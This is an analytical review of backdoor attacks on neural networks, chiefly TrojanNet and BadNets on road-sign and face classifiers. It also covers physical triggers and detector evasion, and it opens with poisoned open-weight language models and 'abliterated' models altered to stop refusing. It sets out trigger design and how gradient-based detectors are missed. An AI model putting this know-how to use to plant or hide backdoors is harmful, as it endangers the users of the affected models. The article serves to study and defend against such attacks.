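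Ordinary tests may still pick up side effects. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* (2026) compares poisoned models with models fine-tuned on clean data. Accuracy barely changed on three common tests of reasoning and general knowledge, but it shifted by between −7.5 and +10 points on TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats popular falsehoods. A user would struggle to detect poisoning this way, because she has no cleanly fine-tuned version of the model to compare against, and a higher score would be unlikely to make her suspicious.

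### Who would download the altered copy?

The attack harms only people who use the attacker's version. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain Problem* (2026) argues that nobody can reliably tell whether a model contains a backdoor, even with access to its weights. *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, a reply on the security blog flyingpenguin, points out that a hostile fine-tune is a new file with a new checksum. Users who verify that they have the original release are unaffected. They can also compare a suspect copy with the original, which is impossible when a company keeps its weights secret.

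That reply is right about people who want the original model, but many want an altered one. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues (2026) count more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that somebody has altered the weights to stop the model refusing requests. Individuals uploaded most of these models, and some have millions of downloads. They all differ from the original on purpose, so a checksum mismatch doesn't indicate a backdoor.

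None of this shows that attackers are using the method. Semgrep, which has a commercial interest in the danger, says there is no public evidence that anyone has deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. Mada says it has already happened, but his example, PoisonGPT, was a demonstration in which a model altered to insert false statements was uploaded to a public site.

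## TrojanNet: the "embarrassingly simple" attack of 2020

At the KDD conference in 2020, Ruixiang Tang, Mengnan Du, Ninghao Liu, Fan Yang and Xia Hu presented an attack that attaches a tiny second network, which they call TrojanNet, to a finished classifier. TrojanNet checks one small square of the picture for a pattern of black and white pixels and overrides the classifier's answer if the pattern is there. The attacker doesn't change the training data or the classifier's weights, so the attack is not data poisoning.

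The paper describes the attack as "training-free", which is true only of the target classifier. The attacker must still train the module, but he can do so before choosing a victim and then attach copies to many classifiers. He must be able to add 32 neurons and some connections to a network, and he needs a user who will buy or download the altered version.

### Sixteen pixels

The trigger is a square of four by four pixels that looks like a scrap of a QR code. Sixteen pixels, each black or white, can form 65,536 patterns, but the attack uses only the 16!/(5! × 11!) = 4,368 patterns with exactly five black pixels. Each pattern can have its own target label, so an attacker could use one to make the classifier label a stop sign as a speed limit sign and another to make it label the same sign as a yield sign. The square covers 1.6% of the 32-by-32-pixel road sign images in these experiments and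 about 0.02% of the ImageNet photographs, which are 299 pixels wide.

A fixed mask picks out the square at a place the attacker chose and passes its 16 values to the module. The module has four layers of eight neurons, followed by one output per trigger. The attacker deletes the outputs he doesn't need, which leaves 739 weights, counting the offsets, for a classifier that recognizes 43 types of road sign. Because the mask is fixed, a trigger far from the chosen place has no effect, so Tang and colleagues tried adding another small network that finds the trigger first.

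### Training the module to do nothing

Recognising 4,368 patterns is easy, and the researchers say an even smaller network could do it. The module also has to output only zeros for every ordinary picture, so they used what they call denoising training. They trained the module on both the triggers and noise, which was made up of other black and white patterns and random patches from ImageNet, a public collection of more than a million labelled photographs. The correct output for every noise patch is a list of zeros.

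For the first 300 of 1,000 rounds, the module trained only on triggers. After that, the researchers raised the share of noise by ten percentage points every 100 rounds. The gradual increase made training faster than a constant mixture did.

When tested alone, the module recognised all the triggers. The researchers also tested it on patches cut at random from the test data of five tasks, one of which used images of spoken digits. Every output stayed below 0.0001 on 99.85% to 99.98% of these patches.

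The ImageNet patches slightly complicate the claim that the attacker needs no training data, because one of the target classifiers was trained on ImageNet. But the attacker doesn't use the labels or alter the dataset, and patches from other photographs would presumably work as well.

### The merge layer

The attacker now has two lists of probabilities, one from the classifier and one from the module, with zeros for any label that has no trigger. The simplest way to combine them is a weighted sum:

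α·y_trojan + (1 − α)·y_original

Tang and colleagues set α to 0.7. A fully confident module then adds 0.7 to the target label, while the classifier can add at most 0.3 to any label, so the target ranks first. The target still ranks first with a less confident module, as long as the module's confidence is more than 3/7, or about 43%, of the classifier's confidence in its own answer. Without a trigger, the module adds nothing and the classifier's top label stays the same.

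The researchers saw a problem with this sum. On a clean picture, no label could score above 0.3, which would make the network look less credible. They therefore divided the sum by a "temperature" τ and applied a softmax, which raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each number and then scales the results so that they add up to 1:

y = softmax((α·y_trojan + (1 − α)·y_original) / τ)

They report that τ = 0.1 works well. With these values, the formula multiplies the module's output by 7 and the classifier's by 3.

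Suppose a classifier for 43 signs gives a clean stop sign a 98% probability of "stop" and spreads the other 2% evenly. The value for "stop" becomes e^2.94, or 18.9. The values for the other 42 labels each become almost exactly 1 and total about 42.1. The new probability of "stop" is 18.9/(18.9 + 42.1), or 31%.

Now suppose the sign carries the trigger for "speed limit" and the classifier underneath still gives "stop" a probability of 98%. The exponential for "speed limit" is e^7.0014, or about 1,098, compared with 18.9 for "stop" and 41.1 for all other classes combined. The final probability of "speed limit" is therefore 95%.

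These figures come from putting the paper's published values into its formula; the paper doesn't give them itself. The merge layer keeps the label on a clean picture but not the confidence. A softmax never changes the order of the labels, so accuracy stays the same, but confidence in a clean stop sign can't exceed 32%, even when the classifier is completely certain.

With 1,000 labels the effect is much larger. The softmax turns a fully confident clean answer into e³, or 20.1, against 1 for each of the other 999 labels, so its confidence falls to 2%. A triggered picture gets 52% for the target. The softmax was supposed to correct the low confidence of the weighted sum, but here it lowers the clean answer's confidence further, from 30% to 2%.

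A user who checks only accuracy won't notice any of this. It would show in a car that ignores sign readings below 50%, because the car would ignore every clean sign and obey only the triggered ones. The attacker could choose a lower temperature, but no single temperature restores the original confidences. At about 0.028, a fully confident answer among 1,000 labels comes out at 98% again, but one that originally had 60% confidence comes out at roughly 39%.

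### The paper and the released code

The researchers published their code, but it doesn't match the paper. TrojanZoo, a software library with its own version of the attack, lists the differences in its documentation. One listed difference is that the released code adds the two outputs without the weight α. According to the documentation, Tang confirmed that TrojanZoo's version should work.

With plain addition, a clean stop sign keeps its 98% instead of falling to the low confidence calculated above. But on a triggered sign, "speed limit" gets 1 and "stop" gets 0.98, so the target wins only narrowly, and only if the module is almost perfectly certain. The paper states that α was 0.7 in all experiments, so it is unclear which version produced the published results. TrojanZoo uses the paper's α and temperature by default, so a network built with the library should show the drop in confidence.

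The other differences matter less. The code assigns noise to its own class instead of training the module to output zeros. The module has five layers in the code and four in the paper's text, but only because the count of five includes the output layer.

### Perfect scores

Tang and colleagues attached the module to classifiers for four kinds of image, with a separate trigger for each label. All figures are percentages except the number of labels.

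| Pictures | Labels attacked | Accuracy before | Accuracy lost (points) | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German road signs | 43 | 97.0 | 0.0 | 100 |
| Faces from YouTube | 1,283 | 98.2 | 0.0 | 100 |
| Faces of public figures | 83 | 87.9 | 0.1 | 100 |
| ImageNet photographs | 1,000 | 93.7 | 0.1 | 100 |

The paper's text gives a loss of 0% on all four, but its table shows 0.1 points on two of them. The notes in trx14's *TrojanNet*, the repository with the released code, also give 0.1% for ImageNet. The original accuracy of 93.7% on ImageNet is very high for the networks in the experiment, probably because an answer was counted as correct if the right label was among the network's first five guesses.

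For comparison, the researchers trained BadNets with a single target label on the first three sets. These reached attack success rates of 97.2% to 98.4% and lost between 0.3 and 3.4 points of accuracy. The retraining attack of Liu, Ma and colleagues had success rates of at least 99.5% and lost 0.16 to 1.4 points. Each of these attacks took about a tenth of the original training time, or several hours to several days, while attaching the module took a few seconds. The researchers didn't try the older attacks on ImageNet because retraining would have taken too long.

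The 100% figures are less impressive than they look because the module's task was easier than a BadNet's. A BadNet has to recognise a sticker on pictures that differ in lighting, background and size. The module receives only the 16 pixels inside the square, and in these tests the attacker set their values digitally, so for a given target it got the same 16 numbers whatever the rest of the picture showed. Once it classifies those numbers correctly with high confidence, the merge formula guarantees success on every picture. A trigger on a real road sign would have to be captured by a camera, which could change the pixel values.

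### A thousand targets by poisoning alone

The paper also argues that data poisoning can't handle many targets at once. The BadNet for German road signs had an attack success rate of 97.4% with one target and 96.5% with two, but only 67.8% with four and 52.3% with eight. Its loss of clean accuracy rose from 0.3 to 2.4 points. The success rate of a BadNet for the faces of public figures fell from 98.4% to 57.1%. TrojanNet's success rate stayed at 100% throughout.

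Tang and colleagues suggest that the BadNet failed because it needs so much poisoned data. For each target, they used a poisoned set a fifth as large as the original training set. At that rate, eight targets require 1.6 poisoned images for every clean one. No sensible attacker would use that many, so the comparison is weak evidence about poisoning in general.

However, Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Universal Backdoor Attacks*, later planted triggers for all 1,000 ImageNet labels by poisoning the training set, without directly modifying the network. The average attack success rate was 80.1% with 2,000 poisoned images (two per label, or 0.16% of the set) and 95.5% with 5,000. On clean images, the poisoned networks were as accurate as unpoisoned ones.

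Their method gives similar labels similar triggers. The attacker runs sample pictures through a public classifier and finds the 30 internal features that best separate the labels. For each label, he records whether its pictures average above or below the overall average on each feature. He prints these 30 yes-or-no answers on the poisoned picture as a grid of black and white squares. Two breeds of dog tend to have similar grids, so a poisoned picture for one breed also helps the network learn the grid for the other.

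To test this, Schneider and his co-authors put one poisoned picture into each of 100 labels and varied the amount of poison in the other 900. As they added more poison to the other labels, the success rate on the 100 rose from almost nothing to more than 70%. Guarding only an important label's own pictures would therefore not protect that label.

They also tried a plain BadNets method, with an unrelated random grid for each label. It failed with 2,000 and 5,000 poisoned images, but with 8,000, or 0.62% of the training set, it succeeded 100% of the time on all 1,000 labels. That is much better than 52.3% on eight labels, and it used a tiny fraction of the poison. The networks learned the random grids only after about 70 rounds of training, when they began to overfit. Tang and colleagues trained their road-sign BadNets for ten rounds, which may partly explain their result, although the two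 experiments differ in many other ways.

Universal poisoning has limits too. With 12,000 poisoned images, it succeeded 99.73% of the time on a set with 2,000 labels, 91.75% on one with 4,000, and only 47.31% on one with 6,000, the largest number the researchers claim to control. The grid also covers 3.8% of the picture, much more than TrojanNet's square. But the attacker needs no access to the network and adds no parts to it.

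The backdoor was hard to remove. Further training on about 12,800 verified clean pictures lowered the attack's success rate by less than ten percentage points. Schneider and colleagues needed about 40% of the clean training set, or more than 500,000 pictures, to remove the backdoor completely without a large loss of accuracy.

### Why two detectors missed the module

Tang and colleagues tested their attack against two detectors. Neural Cleanse looks for a label that unusually small changes to a picture can produce, and NeuronInspect looks at the pixels that most influence each label. Both detectors flagged the BadNet and the retraining attack on German road signs, but neither flagged TrojanNet, which scored about the same as a clean network.

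Both methods rely on gradients, which measure how much the network's output would change if each pixel changed slightly. If a slight change in one corner makes "speed limit" more likely, the defender can make that change and check again, and after many steps she may arrive at something close to the trigger.

In the general formula for a backdoored network, the trojan contributes the term g(x)h(x), where h detects the trigger and g is the attacker's rule. The gradient of this term has two parts:

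∂(gh)/∂x = (∂g/∂x)·h + (∂h/∂x)·g

The defender has only clean pictures, and on those, denoising training makes h equal to zero, so the first part disappears. The second part depends on how quickly h rises as the picture changes, and Tang and colleagues found by experiment that the training makes this rate very small too. That fits the sigmoid outputs listed in the paper's appendix. The slope of a sigmoid is proportional to h(1 − h), so it is close to zero wherever h is, and a search that starts from a clean picture has almost no slope to follow.

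The result has a second possible explanation, which the paper doesn't discuss. Both detectors look for a label that differs from the others. In the sample output in the repository's notes, the typical label needs a change of size 64.5, while label 33 needs only 16.1, so the program flags it. But Tang and colleagues apparently tested the version of TrojanNet with a trigger for each of the 43 labels, and if every label is infected, none stands out. Schneider and colleagues make this point about their own attack, which also targets every label.

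The paper offers some evidence for the gradient explanation. Neural Cleanse produced a pattern for an infected label that was as large as the ones for clean labels, so the search did fail to find the small trigger. A test with a single infected label would have separated the two explanations better.

The researchers also outlined a detector. For each neuron, it searches for the smallest pattern that strongly activates it, assuming that a trojan's neurons respond to unusually small patterns. In a first trial on a neuron from the module, the pattern appeared where the trigger belongs. This may work because denoising training forces only the module's outputs to zero, not its intermediate neurons. But a defender would have to list the network's layers before searching the module's neurons, and that list would include the module.

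### A branch that anyone can see

Gu and colleagues sketched this design in 2017 but ruled it out because their user chooses the architecture. Tang and colleagues assume that the user accepts whatever architecture is in the file, which makes the attacker's task much easier but also leaves the attack visible. Most image classifiers are a chain of layers or a series of similar blocks. In an infected one, a separate path takes 16 pixels from the input, bypasses the whole classifier and rejoins it after the final probabilities. A user who prints a list of the layers would see this path, without needing clean test pictures or knowing what the trigger looks like.

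The damage is also easy to undo. Since the attacker hasn't changed the original weights, deleting the module and the merge layer restores the original classifier exactly. A BadNet has no separate part to delete. And if a user builds the network from her own code and loads only the weights, her network will have no place for the module's weights.

One reply is that few people look. The survey of the Caffe Model Zoo gives this some support, since people kept using a popular model whose checksum didn't match. Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, add that developers very often copy network definitions from public projects, and that several slightly different definitions of standard networks circulate. Some modern networks are also designed by automated search and are so irregular that an extra branch would be hard to spot. If a network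 comes compiled into an app, the user may have no readable list of layers.

This makes the attack plausible against careless users, but it doesn't support the paper's claim that TrojanNet is "extremely difficult" to identify. The detection experiments assume that the defender has full access to the network, which would also let her read its structure, a possibility the paper doesn't discuss. The experiments show only that two detectors miss the module when they examine gradients.

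An attacker who controls the software around the network could replace the neural module with a few lines of ordinary code that return "speed limit" whenever the 16 pixels match the trigger. TrojanNet's advantage is that the rule is stored in the model file, which a reviewer who reads all the code may never open.

### How the press described it

The Daily Swig, a news site run by the security company PortSwigger, reported that the attacker "doesn't need access to the layers and parameters" of the original network, and that this makes the attack feasible on many commercial "black box systems". The first claim is nearly right, because the module uses only the classifier's input and final output. The second is misleading, because the attacker has to insert the module and the merge layer between the classifier and its users, which requires control over the copy they run. He can't attack somebody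 else's online service just by sending pictures to it.

The article also says that a few small patches and a few seconds of computing are enough. Those seconds cover only inserting a module that the attacker has already trained.

In the same article, Tang explains that trojans are hard to detect because a network can't be analysed line by line like ordinary software, even when its structure and weights are known. This is a fair description of a BadNet, whose backdoor is spread over weights that are also used to classify clean images. It describes his own attack less well, because the trojan is a separate module with a simple job. The article doesn't mention that a user could see the added branch.

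### Another attack called TrojanNet

Guo, Wu and Weinberger (2020) also used the name *TrojanNet*, for an unrelated technique, and later retitled their paper *On Hiding Neural Networks Inside Neural Networks*. They hide one network in the weights of another, without adding any neurons. A secret key, which can be as short as a password, determines how to shuffle the weights. For example, a network that reads road signs might recognise faces when its weights are shuffled.

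The sender trains both tasks together, so that one set of weights works in both orders. Sharing weights lowers accuracy only slightly. A network trained only on German road signs scored 97.61%, and one that shared its weights with three other tasks scored 97.52%.

Guo and his co-authors proved that detecting a hidden network is NP-complete, which means nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case. The inspector has to decide whether any reordering of the weights performs the secret task well enough. Even finding one might not prove that someone hid a network there. The researchers took an innocent network trained on one set of small photographs and reordered its weights to resemble a network for a different set. The reordered network classified 90.6% of the second set correctly, close to the 93.35% of a network trained for that purpose.

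Their main example is an industrial spy who smuggles a company's secret model out inside a public one. Somebody with the key has to reorder the weights to activate the hidden network. No sticker or pattern in a picture can activate it, so this isn't a backdoor of the kind in BadNets. The proof also doesn't apply to Tang and colleagues' module, which isn't hidden.

### Backdoors in the architecture

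Bober-Irizar and colleagues' attack is more similar to TrojanNet, because it also adds a path that bypasses most of the network. But their trigger detector uses fixed arithmetic instead of trained weights, so it still works after the user retrains the network from scratch on her own data.

Their first version detects white pixels. With pixel values from −1 (black) to 1 (white), it computes (e^x − 1)^10 for each pixel. A white pixel gives about 224, a mid-grey one gives 0 and a black one gives 0.01. A block of white pixels therefore produces a very large number, which the extra path adds to a later layer, outweighing the normal signal. Since ordinary pictures often contain white areas, an improved version responds only when both white and black pixels appear in the same three-by-three square, as in a tiny checkerboard.

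On small photographs in ten classes, a network with this backdoor classified 80.2% of clean pictures correctly but only 10.0% of those with the checkerboard, which is no better than guessing. A BadNet scored about the same, with 81.2% and 10.1%. The researchers then erased both networks' weights and trained the networks again to recognise celebrities. The BadNet's trigger stopped working, but the trigger for the architectural backdoor still reduced accuracy to chance. In one example, the network labelled every face with the trigger as Will Smith.

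The attacker couldn't have picked Will Smith in advance. The extra signal affects all the labels in the same way, and the result depends on weights that don't exist yet when he designs the network. Bober-Irizar and colleagues say that choosing the label would require a less symmetrical design. They also found that the backdoor needs a direct path from input to output with nothing trainable on it, because otherwise the network may learn to cancel the signal during training. A cautious user can reject any architecture with such a path.

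TrojanNet lets the attacker choose the label, but it depends on the module's trained weights, so retraining from scratch would destroy it. Replacing the final layers to adapt the classifier to new labels would probably remove it too, because the module joins the network after those layers. A BadNet can survive that procedure in weakened form, as one did with the Swedish road signs. Ordinary fine-tuning with the same labels is less likely to remove the trojan, because the module's gradients are close to zero on clean pictures and its weights would hardly change. Tang and colleagues didn't test any of these cases.

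Researchers have paid little attention to this kind of tampering since. The 2025 survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* finds that no mainstream benchmark labels which parts of a network's structure are malicious. Few, if any, benchmarks cover attacks that insert logic into a model file after publication, as TrojanNet does.

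## Whether triggers work on real road signs

An attacker adds a digital trigger to the image file and a physical trigger to the sign itself, where a camera records it. To use a digital trigger against a moving car, the attacker has to alter the image between the camera and the classifier. An attacker who can do that doesn't need a backdoor, because they could replace the stop sign in the image with a speed-limit sign.

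The danger on the road therefore depends mostly on physical triggers, but most of the success rates for road signs come from digital ones. These include Tang and colleagues' 100% and the rates above 90% for the three BadNets stickers. The only physical evidence in *BadNets* is a picture of a stop sign with a Post-it note. In a footnote, Gu and colleagues mention taking "photographs", but they report the result for only one.

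A physical trigger's appearance changes a lot before it reaches the classifier. The trigger looks smaller from a distance and narrower from the side, and sun and shade alter its colours. The car's software then crops the sign from the photograph, a little differently each time, and resizes the crop to fit the classifier. *DETOUR* (2026), a study of backdoors in object detectors, also identifies printing, surface materials and partly hidden triggers as problems. The car takes many pictures as it approaches, so fooling the classifier once may not be enough.

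### A nine-centimetre sticker

TrojanNet's road-sign images are 32 pixels wide. If a stop sign 75 cm across exactly fills the image, each pixel covers about 2.34 cm of the sign's width, and the four-by-four-pixel trigger is about 9.4 cm wide. A sticker of that size is easy to print, but each of its 16 squares has to line up with one particular pixel.

If the crop is off by half a pixel, or 1.2 cm on the sign, each pixel records a mixture of two neighbouring squares, so black next to white becomes grey. If it is off by a whole pixel, the module receives three columns of the trigger and one column of ordinary sign.

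Errors of this size are easy to make. If the software draws its box 10% too wide and too tall, the sign fills only 29 of the 32 pixels, the trigger shrinks to about 3.6 pixels, and a trigger at the bottom edge moves up by more than one pixel. If the sign tilts by five degrees, a trigger at the middle of the bottom edge moves sideways by about 1.2 pixels.

Distance is another limit. With a camera that records 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree view, a 75 cm sign is 32 pixels wide at about 39 metres. At twice that distance, four squares of the trigger fall on one camera pixel, and enlarging the picture can't separate them. Closer than 39 metres, the software has to shrink the crop, which usually mixes neighbouring pixels.

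Lighting also changes the trigger's brightness. In the digital tests, every pixel of the trigger was exactly black or white, but in a photograph, black paint in the sun is dark grey and white paint in the shade is a lighter grey. The denoising training may make this worse for the attacker, because it taught the module to output zeros for ordinary patches of photographs, and a blurred grey trigger looks more like those patches than the original pattern does. Tang and colleagues report no test with a camera, so their results don't show how much distortion the module tolerates.

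### Moving the trigger

Tang and colleagues tested whether a digital trigger still works when it is moved. They used photographs of public figures and tried the trigger at points across the whole picture. TrojanNet and a BadNet both worked only near the preset position, in the lower right corner. The BadNet's attack success rate was 98.4% at that position but could fall to 0% elsewhere.

To fix this problem in TrojanNet, the researchers added a second network, the five-layer Trigger Recognizer, which searches the picture for the trigger and passes the pattern to the module. Their map of the picture shows that this greatly enlarged the area in which the attack worked, but they give no overall success rate. They tested it on faces with digital triggers, so the result doesn't show whether it can cope with changes in size, sharpness or brightness. The Recognizer also adds another unexplained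 part that a user could notice when listing the network's layers.

The first page of the TrojanNet paper shows a stop sign that the network reads correctly without a trigger, and as a yield sign or a speed limit with one. Tang and colleagues write that hackers could "easily fool the system" by pasting a trigger such as a QR code on the sign. Their experiments support this only for triggers added to an image file. With a real sticker, the basic version of the attack would work only if the car cropped the sign almost exactly as the attacker had planned, which he can't control. The corner used in the face test wouldn't work on a stop sign. An octagon 75 cm wide leaves an empty triangle with two 22 cm sides at each corner of its square frame, so a 9.4 cm sticker in that corner would fall entirely outside the sign. An attacker would have to choose a more central position when he built the network.

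Like TrojanNet, BadNets is sensitive to the trigger's position. In *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021) trained BadNets on CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs that are also 32 pixels wide. The trigger was a three-by-three-pixel black and grey square in the bottom right corner. When they moved it by two or three pixels, the attack success rate fell from 100% to below 50%. On a 75 cm sign, that is a shift of 5 to 7 cm. Darkening the grey parts weakened the attack sharply, while brightening them made little difference.

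An attacker who controls the training data can largely stop a trigger from failing when its size or position changes. Li and colleagues trained new networks on poisoned images that they had randomly flipped, shrunk and shifted. Shrinking test pictures by four pixels and padding the edges cut the attack's success rate to 1.6% on an ordinary BadNet, but it stayed at 100% on the new networks. The researchers then printed some of the pictures and photographed them from near and far. The attack failed on the ordinary BadNet and succeeded on the new networks every time. They show only a handful of photographs, which is weak evidence for a success rate, but the results agree with the digital tests.

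The road-sign BadNets probably already had some of this tolerance, because their training photographs contained signs, and therefore stickers, at many sizes and positions. That may be why a real Post-it note worked as a trigger.

### Physical objects on faces

The most careful early test of physical triggers used faces. For *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) photographed ten volunteers indoors and outdoors with a phone. They took 535 pictures without a trigger and 2,670 in which the volunteers wore one of seven ordinary objects as a trigger. The attacker could add mislabelled photographs to the training set but had no control over training. The researchers took three networks that others had trained on faces and retrained the last layers on a set in which a quarter of the images were poisoned.

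These are the attack success rates in percent, averaged over the ten volunteers as targets:

| Trigger | VGG16 | ResNet50 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured dot stickers | 100 | 98 | 96 |
| Sunglasses | 100 | 100 | 94 |
| Face tattoo, outline | 99 | 99 | 95 |
| Face tattoo, filled in | 99 | 99 | 95 |
| White tape | 98 | 95 | 81 |
| Bandana | 98 | 99 | 98 |
| Clip-on earrings | 69 | 58 | 85 |

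The researchers state that every trigger except the earrings exceeded 90%, but the white tape fell short of that on DenseNet. The earrings did badly even on DenseNet, where they reached 85% but clean accuracy fell to 63%.

Wenger and colleagues traced the problem to the earrings' position. The tattoos were about the same size and worked well. Digitally moving the earrings onto the face raised their success rate on VGG16 from 69% to 99%, and moving the sunglasses off the face lowered theirs from 99% to 81%. A network trained to recognise faces relies mostly on the middle of the face, so a trigger beside the face has less influence. By analogy, a sticker on a sign should work better than one on its post, though this experiment didn't include road signs.

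The attack also survived considerable damage to the images. Wenger and colleagues blurred and compressed the test photographs and added random noise, without retraining the networks. The larger triggers, sunglasses and a bandana, often still worked after the network had begun to misidentify people without a trigger. For some of the smaller triggers, the attack's success rate fell along with the network's accuracy on people without a trigger.

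The researchers measured these rates under conditions that favoured the attacker. The attacker supplied a quarter of the training set, and the researchers split the triggered photographs at random between training and testing. The test pictures therefore showed the same ten people and objects as the training pictures, and many probably came from the same sessions. When the attacker could poison only 10 of 75 people's images, the success rate fell to 68% for the white tape and 85% for the dots, but stayed at 97% or higher for the other four triggers.

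In another experiment, the researchers pasted pictures of sunglasses and bandanas onto the training photographs. Real sunglasses and bandanas then activated the backdoor about as well as pasted ones did. This suggests that an attacker could prepare all the poisoned images on a computer and use a physical object only to trigger the backdoor.

### From faces to signs

Pasted triggers seem to carry over less well to traffic signs. According to *BadDet+* (2026), Doan and colleagues found in 2024 that object detectors trained on synthetic triggers generalised poorly to physical ones, including on traffic signs. Their results improved when they added photographs of real triggers to the training images.

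The two findings are compatible. Sunglasses cover a large part of a face photographed from nearby and always sit in the same place. A sticker on a sign may take up only a few pixels of a street scene, and an object detector has to locate the sign as well as classify it. Whether pasted triggers are good enough probably depends on the trigger's size and how much its appearance varies.

In *FIGhost*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) used photographs of a real trigger to vary its appearance in the poisoned images. The trigger is a red heart painted on a sign in fluorescent ink. The ink is transparent except under an ultraviolet lamp, so the attacker can switch the trigger on for one car and then off again. The researchers photographed the glowing heart at different distances, in different light and with different lamp strengths. They generated intermediate versions with software, then pasted the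 hearts onto training images from the German benchmark and a second road-sign collection.

The attacker in this scenario fine-tunes a model and publishes it, as in the model-sharing attacks described earlier. Yuan and colleagues attacked two object detectors and two vision-language models, which give written answers to questions about pictures. They tried to make each model overlook a sign, read a blank sign as a stop sign, or misread another sign as a stop sign.

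They then tested the models on 104 phone photographs of real signs, each 60 cm wide, with the camera and the lamp five metres away. The attack success rate was between 94.2% (98 of the 104 photographs) and 100% for every model and aim. The detectors' average precision on clean images fell by only 0.14 points. This is much stronger physical evidence than a test with one Post-it note, but it still comes from research models tested on phone photographs.

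The main test also took place at 1,000 lux, a light level that favours a glowing trigger. Another team measured 25,000 to 30,000 lux on sunny afternoons in its own road-sign tests. Beyond 20 metres, the success rate fell markedly because the sign was too small in the picture.

Other recent experiments use video, which is closer to what a car records. *Dangerous Cloaking* (2022) used natural objects as triggers to make detectors miss things. It tested four detectors on 19 real-world videos totaling about 11,800 frames and found the attack robust to movement, distance, angle and lighting. But successive frames are nearly identical, so the videos are closer to 19 independent tests than to 11,800.

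*CIS-BA* (2025) uses the way objects interact in space as its trigger, instead of a single visible mark. Its success rate against two versions of the YOLO detector was close to 100% on four videos with a wide range of disturbances, and about 5% lower on two more videos with extreme angles and longer distances. *DETOUR* reports that effectiveness falls sharply as a trigger moves away from the locations used in training. The results probably differ because the triggers do. A relation between objects can stay recognisable at an angle where a small patch doesn't, so the video results don't show that a sticker would work equally well.

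Researchers have also begun to attack models that interpret a whole driving scene. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a trigger that combines graffiti in the picture with text in another language. It reports an average success rate of 90% on DriveVLM-Large when 2.5% of the training data is poisoned. Because part of the trigger is text, this figure doesn't measure how well graffiti works alone.

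### Four production cars

Nearly all of these experiments used networks that researchers had trained or retrained themselves. A commercial sign-recognition system contains a network that outsiders can't inspect, plus software that determines how to use the network's output.

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four traffic sign recognition systems in cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They put adversarial stickers on signs to try to keep the cars from recognising stop signs and 25 mph limits, but they didn't test backdoors. One of their three methods was a version of Eykholt and colleagues' graffiti stickers.

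The team couldn't compute patterns for the cars' own networks, so it computed them for two public networks and hoped they would also work on the cars. It drove each car past the signs at 5 mph on the roof of a car park and repeated every test three times. Of the 30 combinations of car, sign, method and substitute network, two succeeded every time, both against stop signs on the same car, and the rest failed every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests of how well the patterns carried over to other networks.

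Wang and colleagues estimate that their results cover at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous because it counts every car from five brands, while they tested only one model from each of four brands.

An earlier paper, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), found that its altered signs consistently fooled a commercial car's system in real driving conditions. Wang and colleagues' two successes also show that such attacks can work on a production car. But success on one car is weak evidence that an attack will work on another, and Wang and colleagues' successful stickers failed even on the same car's speed-limit recognition.

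These stickers mostly failed to carry over from one network to another. A backdoor attacker doesn't have that problem because he has already changed the network in the car, so the 6.67% rate doesn't estimate how well a backdoor would work. His difficulty comes earlier, in getting poisoned data or an altered model into the manufacturer's system.

### What the car remembers

Wang and colleagues also found that three of the four cars, once they had detected a sign, stored its type and location until they had passed it. This would affect backdoors, because the storage happens in the software that handles the network's output. The researchers showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. In every trial, these three cars still reacted as if the sign were there.

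When a single detection is enough for a car to register a sign, hiding a real sign becomes harder, because the attack has to work at every moment when the car could otherwise detect it. Making a false sign appear becomes easier. When Wang and colleagues took this into account, some hiding attacks with published success rates of roughly 50% to 90% succeeded at most 6.6% of the time.

The same reasoning applies to the fluorescent heart. The lowest success rate for hiding a sign from either object detector was 96.15% per photograph. If a car had ten independent chances to detect the sign, the attack would hide it all ten times with probability 0.9615¹⁰, or about 68%. Successive pictures aren't independent, so the real figure could be higher. The car's memory would help the attacker if the goal were to make a blank board look like a stop sign.

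The BadNets attack, which turns a stop sign into a speed limit sign, works only if the car never recognises the stop sign and detects the false speed limit at least once. None of these tests addressed how a production car would resolve a conflict between the two readings.

Memory also weakens Yuan and colleagues' argument that the drop beyond 20 metres doesn't matter, because a car decides only once it is close enough to recognise the sign. That is true if the network can't read the sign from further away. But if it reads the sign correctly at 30 metres and only misses the heart, the car may store the correct sign before the trigger starts to work. At 30 mph, the car covers those ten metres in about three-quarters of a second.

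### Experiments and incidents

The physical backdoor tests above used research models, and the tests on production cars used adversarial stickers. To test a backdoor in a production car, researchers would need the manufacturer's cooperation or some way to alter the car's network.

These experiments are also not evidence that anyone has used a backdoor on a public road. Tang and colleagues open their paper with a fatal 2016 crash in which a self-driving system mistook the white side of a truck for bright sky, but they present it as an unintentional failure, in contrast to the deliberate attacks they study.

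## Searching the training data for poison

The case against auditing a large training set rests on four claims. Poison can be so rare that a random inspection misses it. People may not recognise a poisoned image when they see one. Automatic filters depend on assumptions that an attacker can break. For many of the largest datasets, nobody has a fixed, complete copy to inspect. All four claims are well supported for datasets of billions of web images, but rarity and missing copies are much smaller problems for a dataset of a few tens of thousands of road signs.

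### How many images an inspector has to read

Suppose a dataset has N images, K of them poisoned, and an inspector looks at n images chosen at random. Each poisoned image has a chance of 1 − n/N of staying out of her sample, so the chance that she misses all of them is about (1 − n/N)^K. For a 95% chance of drawing at least one, she needs

n ≈ N(1 − 0.05^(1/K))

This works well when poison is scarce. When poison makes up a sizeable share p of a large dataset, someone who checks n images at random has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of seeing none of it. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one poisoned image, they need to check about log 0.05 / log(1 − p) images.

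| Size of the dataset | Poisoned images | Images to read | Time at one per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any large set | One in six | 17 | 17 seconds |
| 600,000 | 50 | 35,000 | 10 hours |
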